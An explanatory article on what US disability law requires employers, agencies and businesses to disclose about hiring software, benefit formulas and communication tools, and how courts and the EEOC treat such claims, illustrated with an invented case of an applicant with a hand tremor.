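# What disabled people must be told about automated systems, and whether courts enforce their rights

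## How automated systems reach disabled people, and what there is to disclose

An automated system is software that scores, ranks or sorts people, makes decisions about them, or provides a service by processing what they say and do. Some of these systems use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples, while others apply a formula written by a person. Disabled people meet both kinds when they apply for work, depend on public benefits, or use software to follow a conversation or to speak. The main American law against disability discrimination, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), dates from 1990, before today's kind of hiring software existed. Lawyers, agencies and disability groups disagree about how much anyone must tell a disabled person about these systems, and courts have ruled on only some of the disputes.

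Usually one organisation, the vendor, makes an automated system and another, the deployer (an employer, a state agency, a business), uses it on people. Each holds part of the information a disabled person might want, but the person often deals only with the deployer.

### An applicant, a care recipient and a caption user

Hiring is the most familiar setting. *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), by SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, reports that 46% of organizations expected to use AI in HR that year. The figure covers every HR use, not only the scoring of candidates. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, employers use hiring software to aim job advertisements at chosen groups, score resumes, run video interviews, give computer-based tests and decide who meets a job's requirements.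 Some products predict who will do well by comparing applicants with the employer's successful current staff. The Department points out that this comparison can lead to unintentional discrimination if few disabled people already work there.

If an employer uses a tool that scores recorded interviews, an applicant might answer questions on camera and be rejected days later without learning that software analysed their face and voice, what score it gave them, or what cut-off the employer had set. The Department warns that facial and voice analysis may screen out qualified people who are autistic or have speech impairments.

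Tests can raise the same problem less obviously. In Emotify, a test sold by Criteria Corporation, candidates interpret facial expressions and match them to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, alleges in a complaint to California's civil rights agency that the exercise closely mirrors clinical tests for autism. If so, autistic applicants would need to know in advance what the test involves, because someone told only to expect "a short online assessment" has no reason to ask for a different one.

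Software can also react to a disability that an applicant hasn't declared. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, describes a 2024 experiment in which Glazko and colleagues gave ChatGPT two versions of a resume, only one of which mentioned a leadership award, a scholarship and a presentation connected with disability. ChatGPT usually favoured the version without these honours, and the size of the bias varied with the disability. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, so the result is weak evidence about any product now on sale, but it shows that a line on a resume can be enough to trigger bias. A gap in employment can also act as a proxy, meaning a data point that stands in for a disability the applicant never mentioned.

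The second situation involves a state programme that pays for help at home with washing, dressing and meals. An assessor visits, works through a fixed questionnaire and records each answer as a number. A formula turns the numbers into weekly hours or a yearly budget. In its simplest form it might look like this:

$$B = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $B$ is the budget, $b$ a base amount that everyone receives, each $x$ an answer, and each $w$ the weight that the agency gives to that answer. If the weight on "needs help with eating" is four hours a week, a rating of 2 this year instead of 3 cuts the budget by four hours a week. The recipient may see only $B$. A lower figure than last year's could mean that the assessor recorded a different answer, the agency changed a weight, or the software has an error. The recipient would contest each of these differently, since disputing the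 assessor's rating won't help if the agency has cut the weight.

Someone also had to choose the questions, and that choice can depend on how they understand disability. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) compares hypothetical software for a related task, reviewing evidence for benefits eligibility, under three conceptions of disability. A designer who thinks of disability as a medical condition would have the software search a person's records for diagnoses and impairments. A designer who locates the problem in the person's surroundings would have it look for functional limitations and the barriers the person meets. A designer using the paper's relational model would have it look for documented support needs. All three could start from the same medical records and build quite different tools. This choice matters for a care budget because two people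 with the same diagnosis may need very different amounts of help.

In the third situation, the system may make no decision. A deaf person reads automatic captions in a meeting, a person who cannot rely on speech talks through a device that turns typed text or symbols into a voice, and a blind person asks a chatbot to describe a letter from the bank. All of them hand over data to get the service. Other people can keep a sensitive conversation away from software but, as *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* stresses, people with communication disabilities may have no such option, so their medical and financial affairs pass through the system too. In an older, comparable service, human operators relay telephone calls for deaf people under strict confidentiality rules, and callers can read out a credit card number with some confidence.

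The submission proposes that users of communication technologies be told which of their data the service uses, who uses the data, and for what. It also proposes notifying users whenever this information changes and giving them a simple way to pause collection. The concern extends beyond the content of conversations, because researchers have detected disability from data as ordinary as mouse movements. A system that can do this could also track a condition as it progresses, possibly before the person has a diagnosis. Running the software on the user's own device would help with future data but would not retrieve data already sent to a company's servers. Captions also affect other people in a video call, because the software transcribes everyone when one participant turns on transcription.

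### Four things called transparency

People often ask for "transparency" in all three situations. In *Working with the Machine* (2026), the American Foundation for the Blind cites its earlier survey of 32 AI experts. The experts were unsure whether AI would help or harm disabled workers overall, but they urged transparency and human oversight in candidate screening. Transparency can mean at least four different disclosures, which reach different people at different times. An organisation can provide one in full while withholding the rest.

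The simplest disclosure is notice that a system is in use. The job applicant needs it before the test, while there is still time to ask for a reasonable accommodation, meaning a change to the process that gives a disabled person an equal chance. The deployer is the natural party to give notice, because it deals with the applicant and chose where in the process to put the software. When a company offers captions or a chatbot directly to the public, it is both vendor and deployer. A bare notice might be one sentence, while a data-use notice also covers the three questions about data above.

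Guidance from the U.S. Department of Justice lists notice among the practices that employers "may need to implement." This means telling applicants what type of technology the employer is using and how it will evaluate them, in enough detail for them to decide whether to seek an accommodation. The guidance states that it is not legally binding. Congress put one notice duty in the ADA's employment provisions, which requires employers to post accessible notices describing the Act's provisions. That section contains nothing about the employer's tests.

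Published system documentation records how a system was built and tested, on what data, and where it fails. It describes the system rather than any one person's result, so researchers and disability organisations can read it on behalf of people who lack the time and training. Most of it has to come from the vendor, who knows what data went into the product. The deployer knows the local facts, such as the cut-off score it chose and how its disabled applicants fared. If an agency wrote its own care formula, it could publish the questionnaire, the weights and the data behind the weights. If Newman-Griffis and colleagues are right, a useful record would also have to include the designers' definition of disability, since a reader cannot infer it from accuracy figures.

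An individual explanation gives the reasons a system reached its result about one person. The care recipient whose hours fell wants to know which answer or weight changed. General documentation isn't enough to show this, because the recipient also needs the assessor's entries. The deployer made the decision and would normally owe the explanation, but an employer that bought a score from a vendor may need the vendor's help to explain it. For the caption user, there may be no individual result to explain, and the data-use notice is the main disclosure.

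The last source of information is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands evidence to the other. It can include material a company would not publish, such as internal emails, test results and the formula itself. The defendant must provide it, whether vendor or deployer, and a plaintiff can also subpoena a vendor that is not a party to the case. The evidence arrives after the harm, and often only the lawyers and their experts see it. Under the federal rules, a judge may restrict the spread of a "trade secret" or other confidential commercial information, so the plaintiff's side can learn exactly how a system works without later applicants learning anything. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, describes defendants who refuse to produce anything until such an order is in place, and warns its members against accepting terms that are too strict.

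### Which law covers whom

Four provisions of American law do most of the work:

- Title I of the ADA covers employment, and applies to employers with 15 or more employees, employment agencies and labor unions.
- Title II covers all services, programs and activities of state and local governments, however small the government.
- Title III covers businesses and nonprofits open to the public, among them shops, hotels, private schools and doctors' offices.
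- Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 covers recipients of federal money, as well as the federal government's own programs.

The job applicant therefore relies on Title I. The care recipient relies on Title II, and also on section 504 if federal money helps pay for the programme. Section 504 covers all the operations of a state agency that receives such money, and the whole of a private organisation that receives it if the organisation's main business is health care, housing, education or social services, according to the text reproduced in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Section 794. Nondiscrimination under Federal grants and programs*. Which law applies to the caption user depends on who supplies the captions. A public university falls under Title II. A company selling captions to the public fits best under Title III, though courts disagree about whether that title covers businesses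 with no physical premises. None of the four provisions names software vendors as such, and litigants dispute how far the law reaches them.

All of this protection depends on having a disability in the legal sense. Congress's definition, printed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, As Amended*, covers anyone who meets at least one of three criteria. The first is having a physical or mental impairment that "substantially limits one or more major life activities". These activities include seeing, hearing, concentrating, communicating and working, as well as the operation of major bodily functions such as the immune system. The second is having a record of such an impairment; the U.S. Department of Justice's *Introduction to the Americans with Disabilities Act* gives the example of cancer in remission. The third is being regarded as having an impairment.

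Congress amended the Act in 2008 to restore broad coverage after the Supreme Court read the definition of disability narrowly. Courts must now disregard the benefit of medication, hearing aids and assistive technology, so a person who communicates easily through a speech device still has a disability. Ordinary glasses and contact lenses are an exception. A condition that comes and goes counts as a disability if it would be substantially limiting when active.

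The "regarded as" branch protects people whether or not they have a limiting condition. It applies when someone takes a prohibited action against a person because of an actual or perceived impairment, unless the impairment is both minor and likely to last six months or less. It could cover a candidate rejected by an employer who wrongly inferred a neurological condition from the candidate's unusual manner of speaking. Software makes the reason for a rejection harder to establish, because if the employer receives only a score, neither side may be able to tell whether a perceived impairment affected it.

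### How a lawsuit proceeds

A person with a claim under Title I must first file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. If the person later sues in federal court, the case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the harm, how the defendant caused it and what the court should do about it. Complaints are generally public, which is why much of what outsiders know about disputed systems consists of allegations.

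The defendant can answer the complaint or first move to dismiss it. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's information service, defendants typically argue in such motions that the court lacks authority over the case, that the plaintiff did not deliver the papers properly, that the complaint describes nothing the law forbids, or that the plaintiff lacks standing, which requires a connection to the matter and a harm from it. When deciding whether a complaint describes a legal wrong, the judge generally takes the alleged facts as true, so a ruling for the plaintiff at this stage proves nothing about the software. If the judge grants the motion, the case can end before the plaintiff has seen any documents, even if the plaintiff sued because nobody would explain how the system worked.

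In discovery, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. The material they exchange does not automatically become part of the trial record. Either side may ask for summary judgment, often after discovery. This is a ruling without a trial, on the ground that no factual dispute requires one. If the case reaches trial, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not.

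One plaintiff can also ask to represent many. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024), before certifying a class, a court must find that there are too many members to join individually (more than 40 is generally enough), that they share a question whose answer is central to resolving the case, that the representative's claim is typical of theirs, and that the representative will protect their interests adequately. A class seeking money must usually also show that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones.

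These requirements affect the situations above differently. Everyone whose budget comes from the same formula can ask whether that formula is lawful. Rejected job applicants with different disabilities have a harder time because, as the U.S. Department of Justice notes, a hiring tool may affect each type of disability differently. A video interview that is incompatible with a blind applicant's screen reader may be difficult for an autistic applicant for unrelated reasons.

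A plaintiff who wins may get an injunction, damages or both, depending on the law the suit relies on. An injunction orders the defendant to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction early in the case to keep things as they are until a hearing, or even until after trial. For someone about to lose home care, that may matter more than the final judgment. Damages are money, normally to compensate for a loss. Most suits end before a verdict. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* describes judges encouraging the parties to settle. A court must approve a class settlement, but the terms of many other settlements, and some of the evidence, stay private.

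## The view that disability law already covers automated decisions

On May 12, 2022, the EEOC and the U.S. Department of Justice each published guidance on hiring software and disability. The EEOC's document, *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022), explained how an employer could violate the ADA by using resume scanners, chatbots, video interviews and game-based tests. The document "is not new policy," the EEOC wrote, because it applied principles already in the ADA, its regulations and earlier guidance.

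Both agencies claimed that employers who use such software already have duties under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, but neither argued that Congress should leave the subject alone. People who see no need for a new statute rely on the agencies' claim. Disability-rights litigators also rely on it when they file discrimination complaints about hiring software, as the ACLU did over the Emotify test.

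Their case starts from the wording of the ADA, whose employment provisions cover standards, tests and selection criteria, whatever the technology behind them. A law on "artificial intelligence" has to define the term, so a company can argue that its simple scoring formula falls outside the definition. It can't make that argument under the ADA. The EEOC gives the example of a chatbot that rejects every applicant who reports a significant gap in employment, which requires only a simple rule, not machine learning. If an applicant stopped working to have medical treatment, the rule may screen them out because of a disability.

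### The rules for employers

Title I bans discrimination against a "qualified individual" on the basis of disability and lists the practices that count as discrimination (42 U.S.C. 12112).

The screen-out provision, 12112(b)(6), covers any test or criterion an employer uses to select people. If it would "screen out or tend to screen out" a disabled person, the employer must show it is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. The employer's intentions don't matter. In its commentary on *Section 1630.10 Qualification Standards, Tests, and Other Selection Criteria*, the EEOC applies the rule to criteria that exclude people "even unintentionally".

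"Job-related" and "business necessity" are separate requirements, and *A Technical Assistance Manual on the Employment Provisions (Title I)* (EEOC, 1992) illustrates both. If a secretary only types up recorded dictation, requiring shorthand is not job-related, even if other secretaries need it. Requiring a driver's licence is job-related for a clerk who might occasionally run an errand by car. But driving is not an essential function of the clerk's job, so the requirement is not a business necessity, and the employer cannot use it to reject someone whose disability prevents them from driving.

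A separate provision, (b)(7), deals with tests that measure an impairment instead of a skill. When an applicant has a disability that impairs "sensory, manual, or speaking skills", the employer must select and give tests so that the results reflect what the tests are meant to measure, unless a test is meant to measure the impaired skill itself. The U.S. Department of Justice gives the example of a school district that passes over an applicant with a vision impairment because of a poor result on a computer test that requires sight, although the applicant could do the job. The EEOC included the ability to process information in "sensory skills", so the provision also covers a dyslexic applicant. It is less clear whether it covers an autistic applicant whose facial expressions a video-interview tool misreads, and (b)(6) is probably the safer basis for a claim.

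The accommodation provision, (b)(5), requires an employer to make reasonable accommodations to the "known physical or mental limitations" of a qualified applicant or employee, unless it can demonstrate undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. An employer also may not reject someone because it would have to accommodate them. According to the EEOC, an applicant who tells the employer that a medical condition may make a test difficult has requested an accommodation, even without mentioning the ADA or using the word "accommodation". The employer may ask for medical documents if the need isn't obvious, and it must keep them confidential and separate from the personnel file.

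An applicant's right to accommodation has limits. The employer may choose the cheaper of two accommodations if both work. People who come under the Act only because someone regarded them as impaired can challenge a rejection, but they have no right to an accommodation such as a different interview, according to the EEOC's commentary, published on govinfo.

The last set of rules, 12112(d), restricts medical questions. Before making a job offer, an employer may not conduct a medical examination or ask whether an applicant has a disability, though it may ask about the applicant's ability to do the job. After making a conditional offer, it may require an examination if everyone entering the same job category must take one.

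The EEOC explained that before the ADA, employers often mixed a medical questionnaire in with the other steps of hiring. A rejected applicant with epilepsy or a history of cancer frequently could not tell whether the medical information was the reason. Congress put the medical stage last so that someone who loses an offer right after an examination has a good idea why, even if the employer explains nothing.

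Software could undo the Act's limits on medical questions before a job offer by inferring a health condition at the start of the process. The EEOC said an employer violates the Act by using a tool before a conditional offer if the tool could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions, even if the applicant has no disability. It did not extend this rule to questions only loosely connected to health. For example, a personality test may ask whether friends describe the applicant as "generally optimistic", even though the answer might relate to some mental health diagnoses. But the test may still be unlawful under the screen-out provision if an applicant with major depression is rejected because of a pessimistic answer.

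An employer cannot avoid these duties by buying the test from a vendor. Under (b)(2), an employer discriminates if it takes part in a contract that has the effect of subjecting its applicants to discrimination. According to the EEOC, the employer would likely be responsible even if an applicant told the vendor about a medical problem, the vendor did nothing and the employer never heard of it. *Mobley v. Workday* raises the question of whether the applicant can also sue the vendor.

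### Government services and businesses

The care recipient and the caption user cannot rely on these employment provisions, but the Justice Department's regulations under Titles II and III contain similar rules.

| Duty | State and local government (Title II) | Businesses open to the public (Title III) | When the duty gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eligibility criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, disabled people | 28 C.F.R. 35.130(b)(8) | 28 C.F.R. 36.301 | The criteria are necessary for the service |
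| Reasonable modification of policies, practices and procedures | 28 C.F.R. 35.130(b)(7) | 28 C.F.R. 36.302 | The change would fundamentally alter the service |
| Effective communication, with aids such as interpreters, captions or braille | 28 C.F.R. 35.160 | 28 C.F.R. 36.303 | Fundamental alteration or undue burden |

Title II also bans "methods of administration" that have the effect of discriminating (35.130(b)(3)), and a formula for setting care budgets is plausibly a method of administration. If the questionnaire behind the formula has no question about seizures at night, a recipient who needs someone awake in the house could request an exception as a reasonable modification. The agency could respond that the exception would fundamentally alter the programme. Section 504 imposes broadly similar duties, and the EEOC describes Section 504's employment requirements as mostly the same as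 Title I's.

The communication rules require a government body to communicate with disabled people as effectively as it does with others. Under Title II, it must also give primary consideration to the kind of aid the person asks for. A blind care recipient can therefore insist on reading the letter about next year's budget in braille or with a screen reader. A bank whose telephone assistant accepts only clear speech may have to offer a customer with a speech impairment another way to do the same business. The rules don't determine what a letter must contain, so if sighted recipients get a figure without reasons, the accessible version can leave out the reasons too.

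### Why one person is enough

Most discussion of biased software concerns differences in pass rates between groups. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, sex, colour, religion and national origin, plaintiffs claiming disparate impact typically compare how often a test rejects members of different groups. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, enforcement agencies generally treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

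The ADA works differently because Congress wrote "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities" into (b)(6), so a claim can concern either one person or a class. The EEOC's *Section 1630.15 (b) and (c) Disparate Impact Defenses* defines disparate impact to include cases where a uniform criterion adversely affects one disabled individual, and the agency told employers in 1992 that claimants do not need a statistical comparison. The Uniform Guidelines do not apply to disability.

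Suppose 960 applicants without disabilities take an online memory game and 480 pass. Of 40 disabled applicants, 19 pass. The ratio of the two pass rates is

$$\frac{19/40}{480/960} = \frac{0.475}{0.5} = 0.95$$

This is well above four-fifths, so a bias audit using that rule would not flag the game. But if two of the 40 are blind and could not see the game, neither could have passed. The other 38 have conditions such as diabetes, hearing loss and back injuries, and their ordinary scores hide the exclusion of the two blind applicants. The EEOC used a similar memory game to show the limits of validation, which means evidence that a test accurately measures or predicts a trait important for the job. A game can be valid for most people and still reject a blind applicant with an excellent memory.

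An employer usually couldn't calculate the ratio anyway, because it can't tell which test-takers are disabled. The EEOC also warned employers about vendors who call a tool "bias-free". The phrase typically means the vendor has compared results by race or sex, and evening out those averages does not stop the tool from excluding someone with an uncommon impairment.

This is a serious argument against replacing the ADA's approach with a law that relies on group averages, since such a law could miss the people whom (b)(6) protects. But a claimant who relies on their own case has to prove what the software did to them in particular, and the employer or vendor normally has the evidence for that.

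### An applicant with a hand tremor

An invented case shows what each side would have to prove. Ruth has a tremor that makes her hands shake when she uses them. She applies to an insurance company for a job checking claims for errors, work she did elsewhere for six years. The insurer sends all applicants a link to a game that it describes as a test of attention to detail. Each of the game's 40 screens shows a group of shapes, and the player has 1.5 seconds to click the odd one out. The insurer interviews only applicants who get at least 28 right.

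A typical player needs 0.6 seconds to spot the shape and 0.5 to move the pointer and click, 1.1 in all. Ruth also spots the shape in 0.6 seconds but needs about 1.2 to move the pointer and click. Her total is 1.8, so most of the screens vanish before she can click. She gets 11 right and receives an automatic rejection.

To bring a screen-out claim, Ruth would have to establish four things:

- **She has a disability.** Her tremor must substantially limit an activity such as performing manual tasks, or the working of her nervous system, as it would be without medication.
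- **She is qualified.** She must have the experience and skills the insurer asks for and be able to perform the essential functions of the job, with accommodation if she needs it. Her six years of similar work help here, and she can enter corrections by dictation.
- **The tremor lowered her score.** If she had clicked promptly on the wrong shapes, she would have no claim. The EEOC's example is a wheelchair user who fails a typing test for lack of speed, probably for reasons that have nothing to do with the disability.
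- **She lost an opportunity because of the score.** The automatic rejection at a cut-off of 28 shows this.

The third is the hardest to prove. Ruth knows that her hand shook, but she doesn't know how the game calculated her score. The vendor has a record of each pointer movement, which would show her reaching the right shape too late. Without that record, she might ask to play a version with spoken answers, or offer a doctor's letter about her speed with a mouse.

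If she succeeds, the insurer has to justify the game. It might produce a validation study in which employees with high scores made fewer mistakes on claims. This would help, but the insurer must also defend how it uses the test, including the 1.5-second limit. The EEOC's commentary in *Section 1630.11 Administration of Tests* allows an employer to time a test if speed is one of the skills it tests. Even then, the employer cannot use the result to exclude a disabled applicant unless the job's essential functions require the speed and no reasonable accommodation would help. Claims checkers may well need to notice errors quickly, but it is harder to see why they would need to click on them within 1.5 seconds.

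To use the defence in 42 U.S.C. 12113(a), the employer has to show that the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that the required performance "cannot be accomplished by reasonable accommodation". The insurer would need to explain why Ruth could not have had more time, answered by voice, or checked 20 sample claims instead of playing the game. In 2022 the EEOC addressed a nearly identical problem, in which an applicant with limited manual dexterity faces a timed knowledge test that requires a keyboard or trackpad. The employer has to provide an accessible version, such as one with oral answers, unless that would cause undue hardship. If no accessible version is possible, the employer has to consider another test of the same knowledge.

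The insurer can still set its own standards for the work. If every checker must review 60 claims a day, Ruth must too, with whatever equipment she needs. In its commentary on screen-out criteria, the EEOC says it does not want to second-guess an employer's production standards.

Ruth could also bring claims under (b)(5), because the insurer failed to accommodate her, and under (b)(7), because the game measured her hands when it was supposed to measure her attention. These claims depend much more on what she told the insurer. According to the EEOC's commentary on test administration, an employer generally has to offer an accessible format only if it knows about the impairment before the test. An email to the vendor saying "my hands shake and I may have trouble with the clicking" would be enough. If Ruth discovers the difficulty only during the game, she can ask for an accommodation then. The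 commentary gives the example of a woman whose reading lens is normally sufficient but doesn't work on the test's pale print. The employer must then find her a clearer copy, schedule a retest or make some other effective arrangement.

Even if Ruth said nothing, her screen-out claim would survive on the wording of the Act, since (b)(6) doesn't contain the word "known". The insurer could still cite the EEOC's 1992 manual, which told employers that they need to consider accommodations to a physical or mental standard only when a qualified person asks for one. A court would have to decide how far that advice helps an employer whose applicants didn't know to ask.

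The medical rules could apply too. If the vendor analysed the pointer's path and flagged a possible neurological condition, the insurer would have conducted something close to a medical examination before making an offer.

### What the ADA requires in writing

The ADA requires some documentation, mainly from governments. Under 28 C.F.R. 35.105, each public entity had to evaluate its services, policies and practices and correct any that did not comply with Title II. It also had to let disabled people and their organisations submit comments. An entity with 50 or more employees had to keep a record for at least three years and open it to public inspection. The record had to describe the problems identified and any modifications made, according to the text in FindLaw's *§ 28.35.105 Self-evaluation*.

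A self-evaluation of a care formula would come close to the system documentation that disability groups want. The public would learn from it which parts of the programme the agency had examined and what problems it had found. But the regulation gave agencies one year from its effective date in January 1992 to finish the evaluation, and it contains no schedule for repeating it. An agency that bought scoring software in 2020 can point out that it finished its evaluation in 1993. The agency still has a duty not to discriminate, and a careful agency would evaluate the software for that reason, but the regulation does not clearly require it to write down the results.

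The second piece of paperwork is a public notice. The eCFR's *§ 35.106 Notice* requires a public entity to give applicants, beneficiaries and other interested people information about the Title II rules and how they apply to its services. A care agency could comply without mentioning the formula, by telling recipients that it may not discriminate and that they can ask for modifications.

Section 35.107 requires public entities with 50 or more employees to name someone responsible for compliance and to publish a grievance procedure for the "prompt and equitable" resolution of complaints. A recipient who suspects a software error can use this procedure to raise it with the agency. According to the official commentary reproduced by Corada, a website that collects accessibility rules, people can also complain to the federal government without using the local procedure first, normally within 180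 days of the alleged discrimination. The Justice Department's section 504 rules are stricter for larger bodies that it funds with $25,000 or more. According to the eCFR text, their grievance procedures must meet due-process standards such as adequate notice and a fair hearing. Those rules apply to a police department with a Justice Department grant, for example, but not to a care programme funded by a different federal department.

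Private employers have fewer written duties. Besides the poster about the Act's provisions, the closest thing to a data-use notice is in the EEOC's rules on workplace wellness programmes that encourage employees to answer health questions or take medical tests. Participation must be voluntary, which, according to the commentary on govinfo, requires the employer to give employees a notice of what medical information it will obtain, how it will use the information, who will receive it, what restrictions apply to disclosure and how it prevents improper disclosure. Ruth would be entitled to this notice for a voluntary blood-pressure check in such a programme, but these rules don't require one for the game that decided whether she got an interview.

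### Whether the Act implies a duty to tell people

The main objection to relying on the ADA is that it contains no general duty to tell people that software judged them. An applicant has to ask for an accommodation, and the employer normally has to accommodate only limitations it knows about. Ruth could see that she was playing a timed game, but someone whose resume went through a scanner, or whose recorded interview went through voice analysis, may have no sign that there was anything to ask about. In an EEOC example of the same problem in the workplace, an employer rates productivity partly by keystrokes per minute, and a blind employee who dictates to a computer gets a poor rating and loses a promotion. If the employer had told its staff about the measure, the employee would have known to request a different one.

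Defenders of the Act reply that it implies a duty to give notice. Congress gave applicants a right to accommodation in tests, and nobody can request accommodation for a test they do not know about. An employer that conceals the test therefore takes away that right.

Supporters of this view can cite the EEOC's 1992 manual, though the agency contradicted itself there. In the chapter on accommodation, it told employers that they have an "obligation to inform job applicants in advance" of a test, so that people who need accommodation can ask for it. In the chapter on hiring, it wrote that an employer "may wish" to describe the steps of the application process but is "not required to provide such information". A few pages later, it described informing applicants about tests in advance as something that "has been suggested". The three passages may be partly reconcilable, since an employer could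 be required to announce a test but not to describe other steps, but the EEOC didn't explain them that way.

Even the most favourable passage would give applicants little, because it covers only the fact that a test will take place. Ruth needed to know about the time limit and the mouse to decide whether to ask for something different, and an applicant facing voice analysis needs to know that software will score the way they speak. An employer that runs a scanner over resumes also may not be giving a "test" in the manual's sense, although the scanner's rules are clearly selection criteria under (b)(6).

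The wellness rule can support either side. The EEOC derived a detailed notice requirement from the single word "voluntary", so an agency can evidently base disclosure duties on the Act's general language without waiting for Congress. But the EEOC put that requirement in a regulation and wrote nothing equivalent for hiring tests. An employer's lawyer would argue that the agency would have written one if it had meant to require notice for those tests.

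Based on these texts, the implied duty looks weak as a separate claim but more useful as support for another one. If the insurer had hidden the time limit, it would have a weak argument that Ruth should have asked for more time in advance. That helps people who eventually find out about the software, but those who never do have no reason to look for a lawyer, and their time to file a charge with the EEOC, 180 or 300 days depending on the state, may run out.

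### What the 2022 guidance recommended

The guidance went well beyond the notice in the 1992 manual. The EEOC advised employers to give everyone they assess "as much information about the tool as possible" beforehand, including the traits it measures, how it measures them and which disabilities might lower the result. It asked employers to provide this in plain language and accessible formats, with clear instructions for requesting an accommodation. It also advised them to train staff to handle retest requests from people who had already scored poorly.

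The EEOC said that before buying a tool, an employer "may want to ask" the vendor whether disabled people can use the interface, which alternative formats exist, and whether the vendor checked if the traits the tool measures correlate with particular disabilities. It preferred tools that measure a necessary ability directly. An employer hiring someone to write reports, for example, would do better to look at applicants' writing than to compare their personalities with those of its successful report writers. The U.S. Department of Justice added that employers should examine hiring technologies before using them and regularly during use.

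If employers had followed all this, applicants would have received notice and much of the system documentation. But the agencies could not compel them to. The EEOC issued its document with its Chair's approval and stated on the first page that the contents lack the force of law. Paretti, Ray and Mrkonich, who are lawyers for employers, immediately told clients of the law firm Littler in *EEOC Issues Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Americans with Disabilities Act Considerations* that the document did not bind them. The guidance also could not make a vendor answer an employer's questions or require anyone to publish the answers.

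Employers therefore had to distinguish the EEOC's interpretations of the law from its advice in the same document. When the EEOC wrote that an employer "must" provide an alternative test to someone with limited dexterity, it was interpreting a duty in the Act, and that duty remains even though the agency has since withdrawn the document. The EEOC listed its advice to describe the traits a game measures under "promising practices", and ignoring that advice does not by itself break any rule. The Justice Department's shorter guidance, which is also non-binding, was still online in July 2026.

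## The view that disabled people need documentation before they use a service

The EEOC's advice to describe tests in advance was not binding. Many disability researchers and advocates think that without such notice, disabled people have rights they can't use. A job applicant has to ask for an accommodation, a care recipient has to challenge a budget, and a deaf person has to decide whether to trust a captioning service with a call to the doctor. Each of them needs to know something about the system before they act, but the organisation that runs it may have little reason to tell them.

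*Building A Disability-Inclusive AI Ecosystem* (Aboulafia and Claypool, 2025) applies this argument to hiring. Ariana Aboulafia works at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit, and Henry Claypool at the American Association of People with Disabilities. They want employers to give workers and applicants "specific notice" of the types of AI and electronic monitoring they use, so that people can raise accessibility problems or request an accommodation. They wrote that no regulation required companies to tell workers about tools that analyse faces or voices. That was too sweeping, because some state and city laws already required notices, though they protected only some applicants.

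Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to help. Aboulafia and Claypool say nobody knows exactly how common these tools are, although some research suggests that at least a third of businesses use AI in hiring or at work. A disability organisation that wanted to investigate the tools would struggle to identify which employers use them. An earlier CDT report, which Brookings quotes, described hiring algorithms as having "risk of discrimination written invisibly into their codes".

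The two authors also want people to have a way to act on a notice. If a tool is inaccessible and no accommodation can fix it, they think a disabled person should have the right to opt out and use an accessible procedure instead. For public benefits, they ask agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. Until agencies do, they advise people whose benefits fall to keep records and consider asking a lawyer whether an algorithm was involved. A one-line notice from the agency would give recipients that information without a lawyer.

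### Three questions about data

*Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* states this view most clearly for communication technology, in three questions: "What of my data is being used?", by whom, and for what. Researchers from several centres on accessible technology sent the submission to the White House in March 2025.

Suppose a person who talks through a tablet app types a message to their psychiatrist. If the app's privacy policy states only that the company may share information with partners to improve its services, the user can't tell who receives the message or how they use it. A useful notice would name the speech company that receives the text and turns it into a voice, and state that neither company uses the text for training or advertising. Most people could understand this in a few seconds. The notice should also state how long the text stays on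 a server.

The researchers ask for notice of changes, a simple way to pause data collection, and a chance to opt out in each message about data use. Notice of changes matters because people come to depend on these products. If the tablet app processed everything on the device in January and starts sending text to a server in June, the user's decision in January was based on information that is no longer true. By then they may have spent months setting up their vocabulary and learning the layout, which makes the app hard to leave.

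An opt-out is much less useful if refusing means losing the service. A deaf employee who must either accept the data terms or go without captions in a meeting will probably accept. The opt-out becomes useful when it covers data uses that captioning doesn't require, so that the employee can refuse to let the company train its models on the meeting and still read the captions.

Ordinary privacy notices rarely offer this. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on disclosure, describes the usual American practice as a notice in legal jargon that the user can accept or decline. Some users feel forced to accept because they have no alternative, while others wrongly believe they have control. The survey concerns users in general, but someone who needs the software to speak often has even less choice.

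The researchers who wrote to the White House supported regulation, but thought it would probably be less effective than research and innovation because legislation moves slowly. Their three questions cover what a good service would tell people, and a company could adopt them without any new law.

### Why data use matters more to disabled people

People who depend on a speech device or captions have less choice than other software users about giving up data. A deaf person who switched off captions to keep a conversation about divorce private might not be able to follow it. Over a year, a speech device could process nearly everything its user says to family, doctors and colleagues, which is a more complete record than most people's emails.

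Inaccessible equipment can also force people to give up security that others take for granted. The submission quotes a shopper who couldn't reach the payment tablet in a grocery store and had to ask a stranger to "forge" a signature. The shopper needed a tablet within reach, which a data-use notice would not have provided.

The other reason for concern is that software can infer a disability, for example from mouse movements. The submission cites a 2019 study in which Youngmann and colleagues used a machine-learning algorithm to screen web users for Parkinson's disease. The study is evidence that such screening is possible for one condition, but it doesn't show that any employer or insurer does this, or that the same method would detect depression or epilepsy.

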